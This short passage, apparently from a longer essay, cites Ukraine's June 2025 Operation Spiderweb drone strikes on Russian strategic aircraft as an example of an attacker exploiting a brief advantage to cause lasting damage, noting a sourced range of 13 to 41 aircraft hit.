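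Operation Spiderweb is a recent example of an attacker using a brief advantage to cause lasting damage, although it did not depend on deceiving AI. In June 2025 Ukraine launched coordinated drone strikes on Russia's strategic aircraft. Defense.info puts the number destroyed or damaged at between 13 and 41, so the scale of the success is uncertain. It describes the operation as exploiting the months Russia usually needs to respond to a Ukrainian innovation. Russia could not recover the destroyed aircraft by learning how the drones had reached them.
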